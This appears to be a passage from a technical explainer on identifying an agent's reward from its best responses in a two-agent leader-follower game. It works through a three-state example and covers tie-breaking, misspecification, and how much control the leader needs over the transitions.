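The true reward is (0, 1, 3). The plane has a single perpendicular direction here, (2, −3, 1), because 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and 2 × 0 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 0. The lemma therefore gives this vector and its negative. The average reward is 4/3, so w = (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3), which is proportional to (−4, −1, 5). No entry of Φ may exceed 1/3, which the following scaling respects:

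- φ₁ = (2, −3, 1)/9
- φ₂ = (−2, 3, −1)/9
- φ₃ = (−4, −1, 5)/15

Subtracting each row from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives the leader's policy. In state 1, for example, the leader plays its three actions with probabilities 1/9, 2/3 and 2/9.

| Current state | Probability that the route leads to states 1, 2, 3 | Expected next reward on the route | Expected next reward after jumping | What jumping implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
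| 1 | 1/9, 2/3, 2/9 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2r₁ + r₃ ≥ 3r₂ |
| 2 | 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 3r₂ ≥ 2r₁ + r₃ |
| 3 | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 2/5 | 4/3 | 5r₃ ≥ 4r₁ + r₂ |

Jumping everywhere is a best response because the route offers no better next reward than the jump in any state. The two actions are equally good in states 1 and 2. The route is strictly worse in state 3, where a follower who takes it once loses 0.9 × (4/3 − 2/5) = 0.84.

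The first two inequalities can be read as offers that the follower turned down. The route from state 1 usually leads to state 2. If state 2 were worth more than a mixture of two parts state 1 and one part state 3, the follower would have taken it. The route from state 2 never leads to state 2, and if state 2 were worth less than that mixture, the follower would have taken this route. Its reward must therefore be exactly

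r₂ = (2r₁ + r₃)/3,

one third of the way from r₁ to r₃. Substituting this into the third inequality gives 14r₃ ≥ 14r₁, or r₃ ≥ r₁. Every reward that satisfies these two conditions equals k(0, 1, 3) + c, with k = (r₃ − r₁)/3 ≥ 0 and c = r₁. The feasible set is Aff(r*).

In the plot of x = r₂ − r₁ against y = r₃ − r₁, the first two half-planes lie on opposite sides of the line y = 3x and share only that line. The third half-plane restricts the solutions to the half of the line that runs from the origin through (1, 3). The reward (0, 4, 3), which was consistent with both earlier episodes, fails the first inequality because y = 3 is less than 3x = 12. A follower with that reward would take the route in state 1 and jump in the other two states.

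### What the leader has to know beforehand

The follower jumps in every state in response to this ideal policy, just as it did when the leader always sent the route to state 1. The earlier response left every reward with r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ in the feasible set, while this one leaves only the constants and a single ray of non-constant rewards. The feasible sets differ only because the follower declined different routes.

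A follower with two actions has only 2ᴺ deterministic responses (eight in the three-state game), which is too few to distinguish infinitely many rewards. The theorem still holds because the rows of Φ depend on r*, so the leader's policy already encodes the reward to be identified. A leader who does not know r* does not know which policy is ideal, and Theorem 2 provides no way to find it.

The leader can test a guess about the reward, as Kleine Büning and colleagues show in a corollary. The leader takes a candidate reward r, plays the policy that would be ideal if r were the true reward, observes the response, and uses linear programming to check whether the feasible set equals Aff(r). If it does, then r* belongs to Aff(r), because the true reward is always feasible. As long as r* is not constant, r must then be a positive affine transformation of it. One episode is enough to confirm a correct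 guess, even though the leader never observes a reward.

Suppose the leader in the three-state game guesses (0, 4, 3). The same recipe gives routes with probabilities (2/9, 0, 7/9) from state 1, (5/12, 7/12, 0) from state 2 and (4/5, 0, 1/5) from state 3. Under (0, 4, 3), the first two routes and the jump all have an expected next reward of 7/3, and the third route gives less. The follower's actual reward is (0, 1, 3), under which the route from state 1 is worth 7/3 and the jump only 4/3. The follower therefore takes the route from state 1, and the leader's guess is not confirmed.

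The corollary also includes the reverse claim, that a feasible set other than Aff(r) proves the guess wrong. This claim holds only if a follower with the guessed reward would have jumped wherever the two actions had equal value.

### Rewards that agree under all transitions

The previous section showed that positive affine transformations never change the best responses. Theorem 2 implies the converse. If two state rewards induce the same best responses under all transitions, each is a positive affine transformation of the other.

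Let r and r′ be two such rewards, and suppose first that r is not constant. In the construction for r, playing b₁ everywhere is a best response under r, so it is also one under r′. Therefore r′ belongs to Aff(r), meaning r′ = kr + c with k ≥ 0. If k were zero, r′ would be constant and every response would be a best response under it, including one that plays b₂ in state N. That response is not optimal under r, because b₂ is strictly worse in N, so k is positive. Now suppose r is constant. Every response is then a best response under r, and therefore under r′, whatever the transitions. By the construction, no non-constant reward has this property, so r′ is also constant and differs from r by an added constant.

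Amin and Singh had proved this equivalence by another route, using the normalised rewards described in the previous section. They take two different normalised rewards and build an environment in which the optimal policies differ. If the rewards have different worst or best states, a choice between two states is enough. If those states are the same but the rewards differ in some state in between, the agent chooses between that state and a gamble on the best and the worst. For instance, the rewards (0, 1/3, 1) and (0, 1/2, 1) differ in state 2. If an agent must choose between state 2 and a gamble that leads to state 3 with probability 0.4 and to state 1 otherwise, it gambles under the first reward and chooses state 2 under the second.

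Amin and Singh's definition of equivalence compares two rewards under every set of actions, every transition function and every discount factor. The argument from Theorem 2 needs only two actions and one positive discount factor. It constructs a single environment for r that separates r from every reward that is not a positive affine transformation of it, whereas Amin and Singh's environments depend on both rewards being compared.

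The converse has a simple form because of the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) treats rewards that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Two such rewards induce the same optimal policies under all transitions when they differ by a positive factor and by *potential shaping*, which adds γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where F is any bounded function of the state. Adding a constant c is the special case F = c/(γ − 1). If the reward may depend only on the current state s, γF(s′) must be the same for all s′, so F is constant and potential shaping reduces to adding a constant.

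### The same result for a single agent

The leader's only role in the proof is to induce the transitions, so Kleine Büning and colleagues restate the theorem for ordinary, single-agent inverse reinforcement learning. For any set of states, set of actions, discount factor and reward r*, there are transitions under which "the optimal policy" determines r* up to positive affine transformations. But the result requires at least two actions and a positive discount factor. The construction also leaves the agent indifferent in most states, so it has several optimal policies, and the one that determines r* is to play b₁ everywhere.

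The restated theorem shows that the ambiguity Ng and Russell found comes from the environment in which the expert acts. For every reward, there is some environment in which optimal behaviour identifies it up to positive affine transformation. But an observer watching an expert in an environment designed for another purpose has no reason to expect that environment to identify the expert's reward.

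An observer who can choose environments but has no prior knowledge of the reward needs more than one. Amin and Singh give a method that can use any transitions and approximates the normalised reward of every state to within ε. The number of environments grows logarithmically with N/ε, and each depends only on the agent's behaviour in earlier ones. The theorem's single environment gives an exact answer, but its design depends on r*.

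*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a later paper by two of the theorem's three authors and a new collaborator, studies the single-agent problem in a more practical form. In each round, the learner uses its current beliefs about the reward to choose a new environment. It picks the one where even its best policy is expected to fall furthest short of what an agent who knew the reward would achieve. In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze. If the maze never changes, the expert keeps visiting the same goal, and the learner gets no evidence of the other two. With mazes chosen in this way, the learner located all three goals after three rounds, along with most of the lava squares the expert was avoiding.

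Other results concern an expert with *entropy regularisation*, which receives a bonus for randomising and so favours better actions without always choosing the best one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two such experts with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors are typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. The scale is also identifiable because multiplying the reward changes how often the expert plays each action. For exactly optimal experts, the paper cites an earlier result that suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and shift, the same limit as in Theorem 2.

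Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from the same setting in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that any number of demonstrations from such an expert in a single fixed environment leaves part of the reward undetermined, and that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This is consistent with the single-agent version of Theorem 2, because their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, which leaves more to determine, and their environments come from a fixed list, whereas the theorem allows any transitions.

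Their learner first goes through the environments on the list in turn until its estimate is reliable, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to gain the most information. After n rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment from acting on the estimated reward shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the length of the list. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how strongly the expert randomises. If the learner has the wrong value for that randomness, a version of the guarantee still holds with an additional error term.

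## What must be assumed about how the follower chooses?

Assumption A, that the follower responds optimally, combines several conditions. The follower must choose a best action in every state, including states the pair rarely reaches. It must know the leader's policy and discount future rewards at the rate the leader attributes to it. The leader must also see the whole response. Even if all of this holds, ties between best actions can leave the leader unable to rule out rewards outside Aff(r*).

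### One mistake can reverse the answer

Suppose the leader in the three-state game plays the ideal policy, and the follower jumps in states 1 and 2 but takes the route in state 3 by mistake. The mistake costs 0.84 each time. A leader who assumes that the follower makes no mistakes looks for rewards under which this response is optimal, and finds that they satisfy

96r₂ = 71r₁ + 25r₃ and r₁ ≥ r₃.

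Apart from the constants, these are the positive affine transformations of (96, 71, 0). This reward gives the three states values of 660, 635 and 585. The jump and the routes from states 1 and 2 all lead to an expected value of 626⅔, and the route from state 3 leads to 650, so the observed response is optimal. But (96, 71, 0) ranks the states in the opposite order to r*, and a leader who adopted it would send the route to state 1, the worst state under r*.

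Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that such errors are a general problem. They find that a learner's very mild error about how behaviour follows from reward can lead to a very large error in the reward it infers. They measure the error in the inferred reward with a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

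A follower is most likely to make mistakes where they reduce its reward least. If it maximises expected reward from a given starting state, it loses nothing by acting carelessly in states that the pair never reaches, yet the feasibility inequalities treat its action in every state as a deliberate choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for entropy-regularised experts. If the starting distribution and the transitions are fixed, their behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in states they reach with probability zero.

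The jump in Theorem 2's construction leads to every state with equal probability, so no state is unreachable. In a large game, however, the follower visits each state rarely. With γ = 0.9 and N states, the follower makes an expected 9/N visits to each state per episode after the first step. This is 3 visits in the three-state game but about 0.02 in a game with 392 states, as many as Maze-Maker has. A follower who neglected one of those 392 states would lose little reward, but the leader could infer the wrong reward.

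### What each agent must know about the other

If the leader sees the follower jump in states 1 and 3 but never sees what it does in state 2, it has to keep both the rewards that explain jumping in state 2 and those that explain taking the route there. A leader who sees only trajectories must therefore wait until every state has come up. When each step leads to a uniformly random state, seeing all 392 states takes about 2,600 steps on average, or about 260 episodes. The leader must keep the same policy throughout, and the follower must not change its response.

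The follower needs to know the leader's policy because it plans with the transitions that policy induces. Suppose the leader used to send the route to state 1 and now sends it to state 3, but the follower has not noticed and keeps jumping. The leader takes the jumping as a refusal to go to state 3 and infers that r₁ + r₂ ≥ 2r₃. This inequality excludes r* and allows (0, 3, 1).

A follower who estimates the leader's policy from past actions makes smaller errors, but even these matter under the ideal policy. The jump and the route are equally good in states 1 and 2, so the slightest error in estimating the route's probabilities determines which one the follower chooses. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the game in which the follower sees the leader's actions but not its policy.

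Assuming the wrong discount factor can also mislead the leader. Suppose the leader sends a route that goes from state 1 to state 2, and from states 2 and 3 to state 3. In state 1, the follower can follow the route and be certain to reach state 3 in two steps. Or it can jump, with a one in three chance of reaching state 3 immediately and a one in three chance of staying in state 1. Under r*, a follower with γ = 0.9 takes the route, while a follower with γ below 1/2 jumps.

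If the follower jumps in state 1 and takes the route elsewhere, the jump must lead to at least as high a value on average as state 2 has, so V₃ − V₂ ≥ V₂ − V₁. Writing the values in terms of the rewards turns this into

(1 − γ)(r₃ − r₂) ≥ r₂ − r₁.

A follower with γ = 0.4 and the true reward r* jumps in state 1, since 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. A leader who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the step from state 2 to state 3 is worth at least ten times as much as the step from state 1 to state 2. Under r* it is worth only twice as much, so the leader discards the true reward.

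*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for rewards that may depend on the whole transition. If an agent behaves identically under all rewards that differ by potential shaping, a learner with the wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies, except in trivial environments. A similar result applies to learners who are wrong about the transitions, such as a leader whose follower misunderstands its policy. Both results require the optimal policies to match exactly. A small error in the discount factor or the transitions will presumably lead to a reward whose optimal policies are similar to the true ones.

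An error in the discount factor γ does not affect the ideal policy if the follower jumps everywhere, because the condition Φr ≥ 0 does not contain γ.

The leader cannot always learn how the follower chooses, and may have to assume a model of this instead. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner who prefers simple explanations cannot recover both a reward and a model of the agent's behaviour from a single data set.

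### Four best responses to one policy

Even when all these conditions hold, the follower is indifferent between the jump and the route in states 1 and 2 of the ideal policy, so it has four deterministic best responses. The proof of Theorem 2 covers only the one in which the follower jumps everywhere. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not work through the other three, but their inequalities are enough to resolve them.

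Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the values of the states under the observed response and a candidate reward. The ideal policy's route probabilities give these conditions:

- In state 1, jumping is optimal if 2V₁ + V₃ ≥ 3V₂, and taking the route is optimal if 3V₂ ≥ 2V₁ + V₃.
- In state 2, jumping is optimal if 3V₂ ≥ 2V₁ + V₃, and taking the route is optimal if 2V₁ + V₃ ≥ 3V₂.
- In state 3, jumping is optimal if 5V₃ ≥ 4V₁ + V₂.

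If the follower jumps in both states 1 and 2, or takes the route in both, the conditions for these states are opposite inequalities, so 3V₂ = 2V₁ + V₃. The route and the jump are then equally good in both states, so the values are the same as if the follower always jumped. Each value equals the reward plus a constant that is the same for every state, so the conditions hold for r as well as V, and the feasible set is Aff(r*).

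If the follower takes the route in state 1 and jumps in state 2, both conditions are 3V₂ ≥ 2V₁ + V₃, and nothing forces equality. Let g be the amount by which the expected next value on the route from state 1 exceeds that of the jump:

g = (3V₂ − 2V₁ − V₃)/9.

Let m be the average of the three values. The follower jumps in states 2 and 3, so V₂ = r₂ + 0.9m and V₃ = r₃ + 0.9m, while V₁ = r₁ + 0.9m + 0.9g. Substituting these into the definition of g gives

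10.8g = 3r₂ − 2r₁ − r₃.

The condition g ≥ 0 is therefore equivalent to 3r₂ ≥ 2r₁ + r₃. In state 3, the condition becomes 5r₃ − 4r₁ − r₂ ≥ 3.6g, which simplifies to 8r₃ ≥ 5r₁ + 3r₂. The reward (0, 4, 3) satisfies both, since 12 ≥ 3 and 24 ≥ 12.

A direct check confirms this. Under the reward (0, 4, 3), the response gives the three states values of 24, 27.25 and 26.25, so a jump leads to a state worth 25.83 on average. The routes from states 1, 2 and 3 lead to average values of 26.67, 25 and 25.3, so a follower with this reward takes the route in state 1 and jumps in the other two.

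The same calculation for the remaining response completes the list.

| Response in states 1, 2, 3 | Feasible rewards | A feasible reward outside Aff(r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, jump, jump | Aff(r*) | None |
| Route, route, jump | Aff(r*) | None |
| Route, jump, jump | 3r₂ ≥ 2r₁ + r₃ and 8r₃ ≥ 5r₁ + 3r₂ | (0, 4, 3) |
| Jump, route, jump | 3r₂ ≤ 2r₁ + r₃ and 32r₃ ≥ 27r₁ + 5r₂ | (10, 0, 9) |

In the plane with coordinates x = r₂ − r₁ and y = r₃ − r₁, the last two responses each leave a wedge of possible rewards with r* on its edge. A leader who adopted the reward (0, 4, 3) would send the route to state 2, and one who adopted (10, 0, 9) would send it to state 1.

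The share of the follower's deterministic best responses that identify the reward shrinks as the number of states grows. With N states, the constructed policy leaves the follower indifferent in N − 1 of them, so there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ deterministic best responses. The lemma behind the construction relies on the vectors φ₁ to φ_{N−1} adding up to zero. Taking the route instead of jumping in a state reverses the sign of that state's vector. The sum stays zero only if the follower reverses all of the vectors or none, so only two of the 2ᴺ⁻¹ responses narrow the possible rewards to Aff(r*).

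When Kleine Büning and colleagues analyse their algorithm, they assume that the follower chooses uniformly at random among equally good policies. Under that assumption, the ideal policy succeeds in one episode with probability 1/2 for three states and 1/256 for ten states.

### Why an exact answer needs ties

With three or more states, the leader cannot avoid the problem by choosing a policy to which the follower has only one best response, because no such policy can narrow the feasible set to Aff(r*). Kleine Büning and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from their feasibility inequalities alone.

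Suppose that in every episode so far the follower's response was deterministic and strictly better than any alternative in every state. Then r* satisfies every inequality strictly, except the trivial 0 ≥ 0 for the actions the follower played. There are finitely many inequalities, so the strict ones have a smallest margin, d > 0.

Suppose each state's reward changes by at most ε. The absolute entries in each row of P − P_b add up to at most 2, and those in each row of (I − γP)⁻¹ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the left-hand side of each inequality changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If ε ≤ d(1 − γ)/2, every inequality still holds, so every reward in a small box around r* is feasible. The box has N dimensions and Aff(r*) lies in a plane, so when N ≥ 3 the box contains rewards outside Aff(r*).

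This obstacle does not arise with two states. If r₂ is greater than r₁, every reward that ranks the states the same way is a positive affine transformation of r*, and one strict response can establish the ranking.

With three or more states, finitely many deterministic responses can therefore leave exactly Aff(r*) only if some of them involve ties. The ties must also depend on the reward. If one action is a copy of another, the two tie under every reward, so the follower's choice between them is uninformative. Near a non-constant r*, only the inequalities that r* satisfies with equality exclude any rewards, and together they must confine the remaining candidates to a plane. By the result of Davis cited in the previous section, this takes at least N − 1 such inequalities.

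A leader that needs only an approximate answer does not need ties between the follower's actions. Suppose the leader in the three-state game changes the route probabilities to 2/15, 2/3 and 1/5 from state 1, and to 17/30, 0 and 13/30 from state 2. Under r*, these routes offer expected next rewards of 19/15 and 13/10, both slightly less than the jump's 4/3, so jumping everywhere is the only best response. The feasible rewards are then those with r₃ ≥ r₁ and r₂ between 0.3 and 0.4 of the way from r₁ to r₃. Under r*, r₂ is 1/3 of the way. The leader can narrow the interval by making the routes more attractive, but the follower must then notice smaller differences, and the jump is already better by only 0.03 in state 2.

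No policy with ties can guarantee Aff(r*) for every way the follower might break them. Let q be a reward outside the plane that contains Aff(r*), and consider followers with rewards r* + εq for smaller and smaller positive ε. They have only finitely many deterministic responses, so some response is optimal for infinitely many of these rewards. The feasibility conditions are non-strict inequalities, so this response remains optimal in the limit, when the reward is r*. A follower with the true reward may therefore play it, and the feasible set then contains rewards outside Aff(r*). In effect, this follower uses q to break ties, for example because it slightly prefers state 2 when everything else is equal.

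### Testing a guess

Corollary 2, the test of a guessed reward described in the previous section, does not help the leader find a guess. A guess drawn at random from a continuous range of rewards has zero probability of being right. The test is more useful when the leader has a short list of candidates. For instance, if it knows that the target is in one of ten rooms, it can test the rooms one at a time.

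Ties can make the test reject a correct guess, and a constant r* can make it accept a wrong one.

Suppose the leader correctly guesses (0, 1, 3), and the follower takes the route in state 1 and jumps elsewhere. The feasible set is then a wedge, not Aff(r), so the test rejects the true reward. The corollary's proof does not cover this case because it applies Theorem 2 to whichever best response the follower plays. If the follower breaks ties at random, the test rejects a correct guess half the time in this game.

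A wrong guess can produce the same pattern. When the leader guessed (0, 4, 3) in the previous section, the follower, whose reward was r*, took the route in state 1 and jumped in the other two states. Under (0, 4, 3), the jump and the route are equally good in states 1 and 2, so a follower with that reward could have made the same choices. The leader therefore cannot reject the guess after this episode. It can reject a guess only if the guess is infeasible, as (0, 4, 3) would be if the follower had taken the route in state 3. If the guess is feasible but the feasible set is larger than Aff(r), the test is inconclusive.

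The opposite error occurs when r* is constant. Every response is then optimal, so the follower may jump everywhere when the leader tests (0, 1, 3). In that case the feasible set is Aff((0, 1, 3)), so the leader accepts a reward that is not a positive affine transformation of r*. A follower who chooses at random among its eight deterministic responses causes this error with probability 1/4. The pair loses no reward, but the leader is wrong about what the follower wants.

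### Dealing with ties

The agents can agree on a tie-breaking convention, for example that the follower jumps whenever the two actions are equally good. A correct guess then always passes the test. The convention also makes a route more informative, because the follower takes it only when it is strictly better. In the test of (0, 4, 3), the route in state 1 would then refute the guess immediately. A follower with a constant reward would always jump, so taking a route even once rules out a constant reward. However, the follower must know the convention and recognise exact ties.

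Without a convention, the leader can repeat the same policy and rely on the follower to break ties afresh in each episode. If the follower takes the route only in state 1 in one episode and only in state 2 in another, the two wedges overlap in exactly Aff(r*). A correct guess therefore remains undecided after n episodes only if the follower took the route only in state 1 every time or only in state 2 every time. With random tie-breaking, this has probability 2/4ⁿ, which is 1/8 after two episodes and about 0.2% after five.

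Repetition helps even more in large games. With an ideal policy for 392 states, the probability that one response narrows the possible rewards to Aff(r*) is 1/2³⁹⁰. But the leader can combine the responses from several episodes, and together they fail to do so only if the follower has always jumped in some tied state and always taken the route in another. After ten episodes, the probability of success is about 90%.

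Repeating the test also reveals its other errors. If the guess (0, 4, 3) is wrong and the true reward is (0, 1, 3), the follower strictly prefers its response and repeats it every time. A follower with the guessed reward would repeat that response every time with probability only 1/4ⁿ. When the leader tests (0, 1, 3), a follower with a constant reward will eventually take the route in state 3, which a follower with reward (0, 1, 3) would never do.

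Repetition doesn't help if the follower always breaks ties in the same way. If its habit depends on the names of the actions, a leader who can induce any transitions can swap which action leads to the jump and which to the route in some states to get different responses. If the habit comes from a slight preference between states, this swap makes no difference.

Finally, the follower may mix the tied actions within a single policy. If it sometimes jumps and sometimes takes the route in state 1, both actions must be optimal there, so 3V₂ = 2V₁ + V₃, and the feasible set is Aff(r*) whatever the follower does in state 2. One episode is enough if the leader sees the follower's probabilities or sees it take both actions.

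Much of the theory assumes that the follower plays every optimal action. Skalse and Abate define the optimal policy as the one that plays all optimal actions with equal probability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat each source of evidence as a function from rewards to data, and ask which rewards lead to the same data. A follower who plays every optimal action fits this framework, but one who picks a best response arbitrarily does not, because the reward (0, 1, 3) can then lead to four different responses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy that plays every optimal action determines the reward up to transformations that leave the same actions optimal in every state.

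In the three-state game, a follower of this kind responds to the ideal policy by mixing in states 1 and 2 and jumping in state 3. It would also mix in state 3 if the reward were constant, so the leader can rule out constant rewards, and only the positive affine transformations of r* remain. This depends on the follower never playing a worse action. If the follower occasionally took the route in state 3 by mistake, the leader would see it mix everywhere and have to conclude that all three states have the same reward.

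## How much must the leader's policy be able to change?

Theorem 2 also rests on assumption B, that the leader can induce any transitions. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not count the actions this would take, but the number follows directly from the assumption and is enormous even for games of modest size. The construction in their proof uses only a small part of this ability, and a much weaker condition is enough.

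### Counting the leader's actions

The leader chooses its action probabilities separately in each state, so we can work out the reachable transitions one state at a time. In a given state, each leader action determines a distribution over next states for each follower action. Together, these distributions make up one point in the space of possible transitions. By mixing its actions, the leader can reach any weighted average of the points for its individual actions. The set of all these averages is the *convex hull* of the points.

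Assumption B requires this hull to contain all possible transitions, including deterministic ones. Suppose the leader wants b₁ to lead to state 1 for certain and b₂ to lead to state 2 for certain. A mixture of actions achieves this only if every action in the mixture does, so the leader needs a single action that does it. The same holds for every other way of assigning a next state to each follower action. With N states and |B| follower actions, there are N^|B| such assignments, so the leader needs at least that many actions. One action per assignment is also enough, because any transitions are a mixture of these assignments.

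With three states and two follower actions, the leader needs nine actions, but in the three-state game it has only three. Maze-Maker has 392 states and four follower actions, so its leader would need 392⁴ actions, about 2.4 × 10¹⁰, but it has only six. Even if two of the four follower actions were always copies of the others, the leader would need 392² = 153,664 actions.

Amin and Singh call an experimenter with such power omnipotent and consider this unrealistic. For example, someone who builds walls in a maze cannot make a single step lead from a bottom corner to a top corner. But their method for the omnipotent experimenter needs much less power than that. In every environment it uses, one action stays put or could be relabelled to do so, and the other leads to a state or a gamble that the experimenter chooses. A leader with N actions, one for each destination, could create all of these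 environments.

### Small changes are enough

Multiplying a row of Φ by a positive number does not change its half-space. The leader can therefore shrink the difference between the two follower actions without changing the feasible set.

Suppose that the leader in the three-state game has little control over the route. With probability 0.1 the route leads to the state the leader chose, and otherwise it leads to a random state, as the jump does. If the leader plays the ideal policy from the earlier section, the route now has these probabilities:

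| Current state | Probability that the route leads to states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28/90, 33/90, 29/90 |
| 2 | 32/90, 27/90, 31/90 |
| 3 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 |

Although no probability differs from 1/3 by more than 1/30, the jump is still exactly as good as the route in states 1 and 2 and better in state 3. A follower who jumps everywhere still rules out every reward outside Aff(r*). But with such weak control, the follower loses only 0.084 instead of 0.84 by taking the route once in state 3, so a fallible follower is more likely to make that mistake.

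This suggests a weaker condition than assumption B. It does not appear in Kleine Büning and colleagues' paper, but their inequalities imply it. Suppose the follower has exactly two actions, γ is positive, and the following holds in every state:

- Some mixture that uses all of the leader's actions makes b₁ and b₂ lead to the same distribution over next states.
- Small changes to this mixture can move the difference between the two distributions in any direction. (The entries of this difference always sum to zero.)

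The leader then has an ideal policy for every possible r*.

To see why, suppose first that the leader cannot affect b₁, so P_{b₁} is a fixed matrix. For a small positive number c, let the leader choose its mixture in each state s so that the difference between b₁ and b₂ is

cφ_s(I − γP_{b₁}).

The entries of this vector sum to zero, because those of φ_s do and every row of I − γP_{b₁} has the same sum. By the second part of the condition, the leader can therefore produce this difference if c is small enough. The feasibility condition multiplies the difference by (I − γP_{b₁})⁻¹, which leaves cφ_s. The condition is therefore cΦr ≥ 0, and the feasible set is Aff(r*). The published proof uses a uniform b₁ to simplify the algebra, but any P_{b₁} will do.

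If the leader's mixture also affects b₁, the required difference changes as the leader adjusts the mixture. The leader can compute this difference, adjust the mixture, recompute P_{b₁} and repeat. Each correction is smaller than the previous one by a factor proportional to c, so for small c the process converges to a mixture that gives exactly cΦ.

The differences lie in a space of N − 1 dimensions, because their entries sum to zero. By the result of Davis cited earlier, the leader needs at least N actions to move in every direction from a point in that space. The three-state game has three leader actions, which is the minimum. When the leader plays each with probability 1/3, the route has the same distribution as the jump, and the leader can then shift the route's probabilities in any direction. With 392 states and two follower actions, 392 suitable leader actions would be enough, instead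 of 153,664.

With more than two follower actions, the leader must also keep the additional actions from being better than b₁. It can do so if it can steer the difference between b₁ and each other action separately, which takes at least (|B| − 1)(N − 1) + 1 leader actions. For a game of Maze-Maker's size, that minimum is 1,174.

Maze-Maker is far from meeting the condition, because its leader has too few actions and the cart moves at most one cell per step. The maze may still have an ideal policy, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their experiments, Kleine Büning and colleagues instead let the leader learn from a series of episodes.

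### Measuring influence

In an appendix, Kleine Büning and colleagues discuss a measure of an agent's power over the transitions, called its *influence*. The leader's influence is

max Σ_s′ |T(s′ | s, a, b) − T(s′ | s, a′, b)|,

where the maximum is over all states s, all pairs of leader actions a and a′, and all follower actions b. It is the largest change in the distribution over next states that the leader can cause by switching actions while the follower's action stays the same. The value is 0 if the leader's action never matters and 2 if a switch can lead to entirely different states. The follower's influence has the same definition with the roles reversed. In the three-state game, the leader's influence is 2 and the follower's is 4/3.

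Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that if the leader has no influence, the problem reduces to the ordinary single-agent setting, because the follower can ignore the leader and its environment never changes. They also note that a follower with no influence reveals nothing about the reward, because its actions make no difference to what happens.

The influence measure comes from Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), who study two agents with the same reward but different beliefs about the transitions. In their example, a driver may wrongly override a self-driving car because people give too much weight to rare events. They define influence separately for each state and use it to bound how much the expected reward can change when an agent changes its policy.

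Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, study a learner whose partner keeps adapting its policy. They define influence as the largest ratio of a change in the transitions to the change in policy that caused it. Kleine Büning and colleagues write that Radanovic and colleagues adopted the 2017 definition, but Radanovic and colleagues call theirs only similar. Their ratio lies between 0 and 1 and is exactly half the measure above, so the two definitions differ only in scale.

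The size of the leader's influence affects how much reward is at stake. In the original three-state game, a leader who knows r* sends the route to state 3 and raises the value of state 1 from 12 to 27. If the leader's choice takes effect only one time in ten, its influence falls from 2 to 0.2, and the same policy raises the value only to 13.5. The gain from knowing the reward is a tenth as large, but the leader can still learn the reward exactly.

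### Why the direction of influence matters

A leader can also have the greatest possible influence and be unable to identify the reward. Suppose that the leader can send the route to state 1 or state 2, but never to state 3. Its influence is 2, because its two actions lead to different states. Under r*, the route then has an expected next reward of at most 1, while the jump has 4/3, so the follower jumps whatever the leader does. After every possible leader policy, the feasible rewards are those with

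r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ and r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂.

These include (1, 0, 3), so the leader never finds out whether state 1 or state 2 is better.

Now suppose instead that the leader can send the route to either of the two states the pair is not in, but cannot send it back to the current state. The leader again has two actions in each state and an influence of 2, but this time it has an ideal policy for r*. From state 1, it sends the route to state 2 with probability 5/6 and to state 3 with probability 1/6. From state 2, it sends the route to state 1 with probability 5/9 and to state 3 with probability 4/9. From state 3, it always sends the route to state 1. Both mixed routes have an expected next reward of 4/3, the same as the jump, so jumping everywhere is a best response. The first two states give

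2r₁ + r₃ ≥ 3r₂ and 3r₂ ≥ 2r₁ + r₃,

which are the same two inequalities as under the original ideal policy. State 3 gives r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁, which then reduces to r₃ ≥ r₁, and the feasible set is Aff(r*).

| What the leader controls | Leader actions per state | Leader's influence | Is there an ideal policy for r*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the route to any state | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| The same, but effective one time in ten | 3 | 0.2 | Yes |
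| Sends the route to either of the other two states | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Sends the route to state 1 or state 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

The leaders in the last two rows differ only in the directions they can shift the route's probabilities. To identify r*, the leader must be able to offer two routes that are exactly as good as the jump but differ from it in opposite directions. A leader who can use only states 1 and 2 cannot offer any such route.

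The follower's influence has a similar limitation, because the measure takes the maximum over states. Suppose the follower has two actions and plays one of them in each state. The leader then gets N inequalities and needs all of them, because confining the rewards to a plane takes at least N − 1 ties, and excluding −r* takes one more inequality. If the route from state 3 always led to a random state, as the jump does, the follower's influence would still be 4/3 because of the other two states. But state 3 would contribute only 0 ≥ 0, and no leader policy would be ideal. The 2017 definition would reveal the problem because it gives a value for each state.

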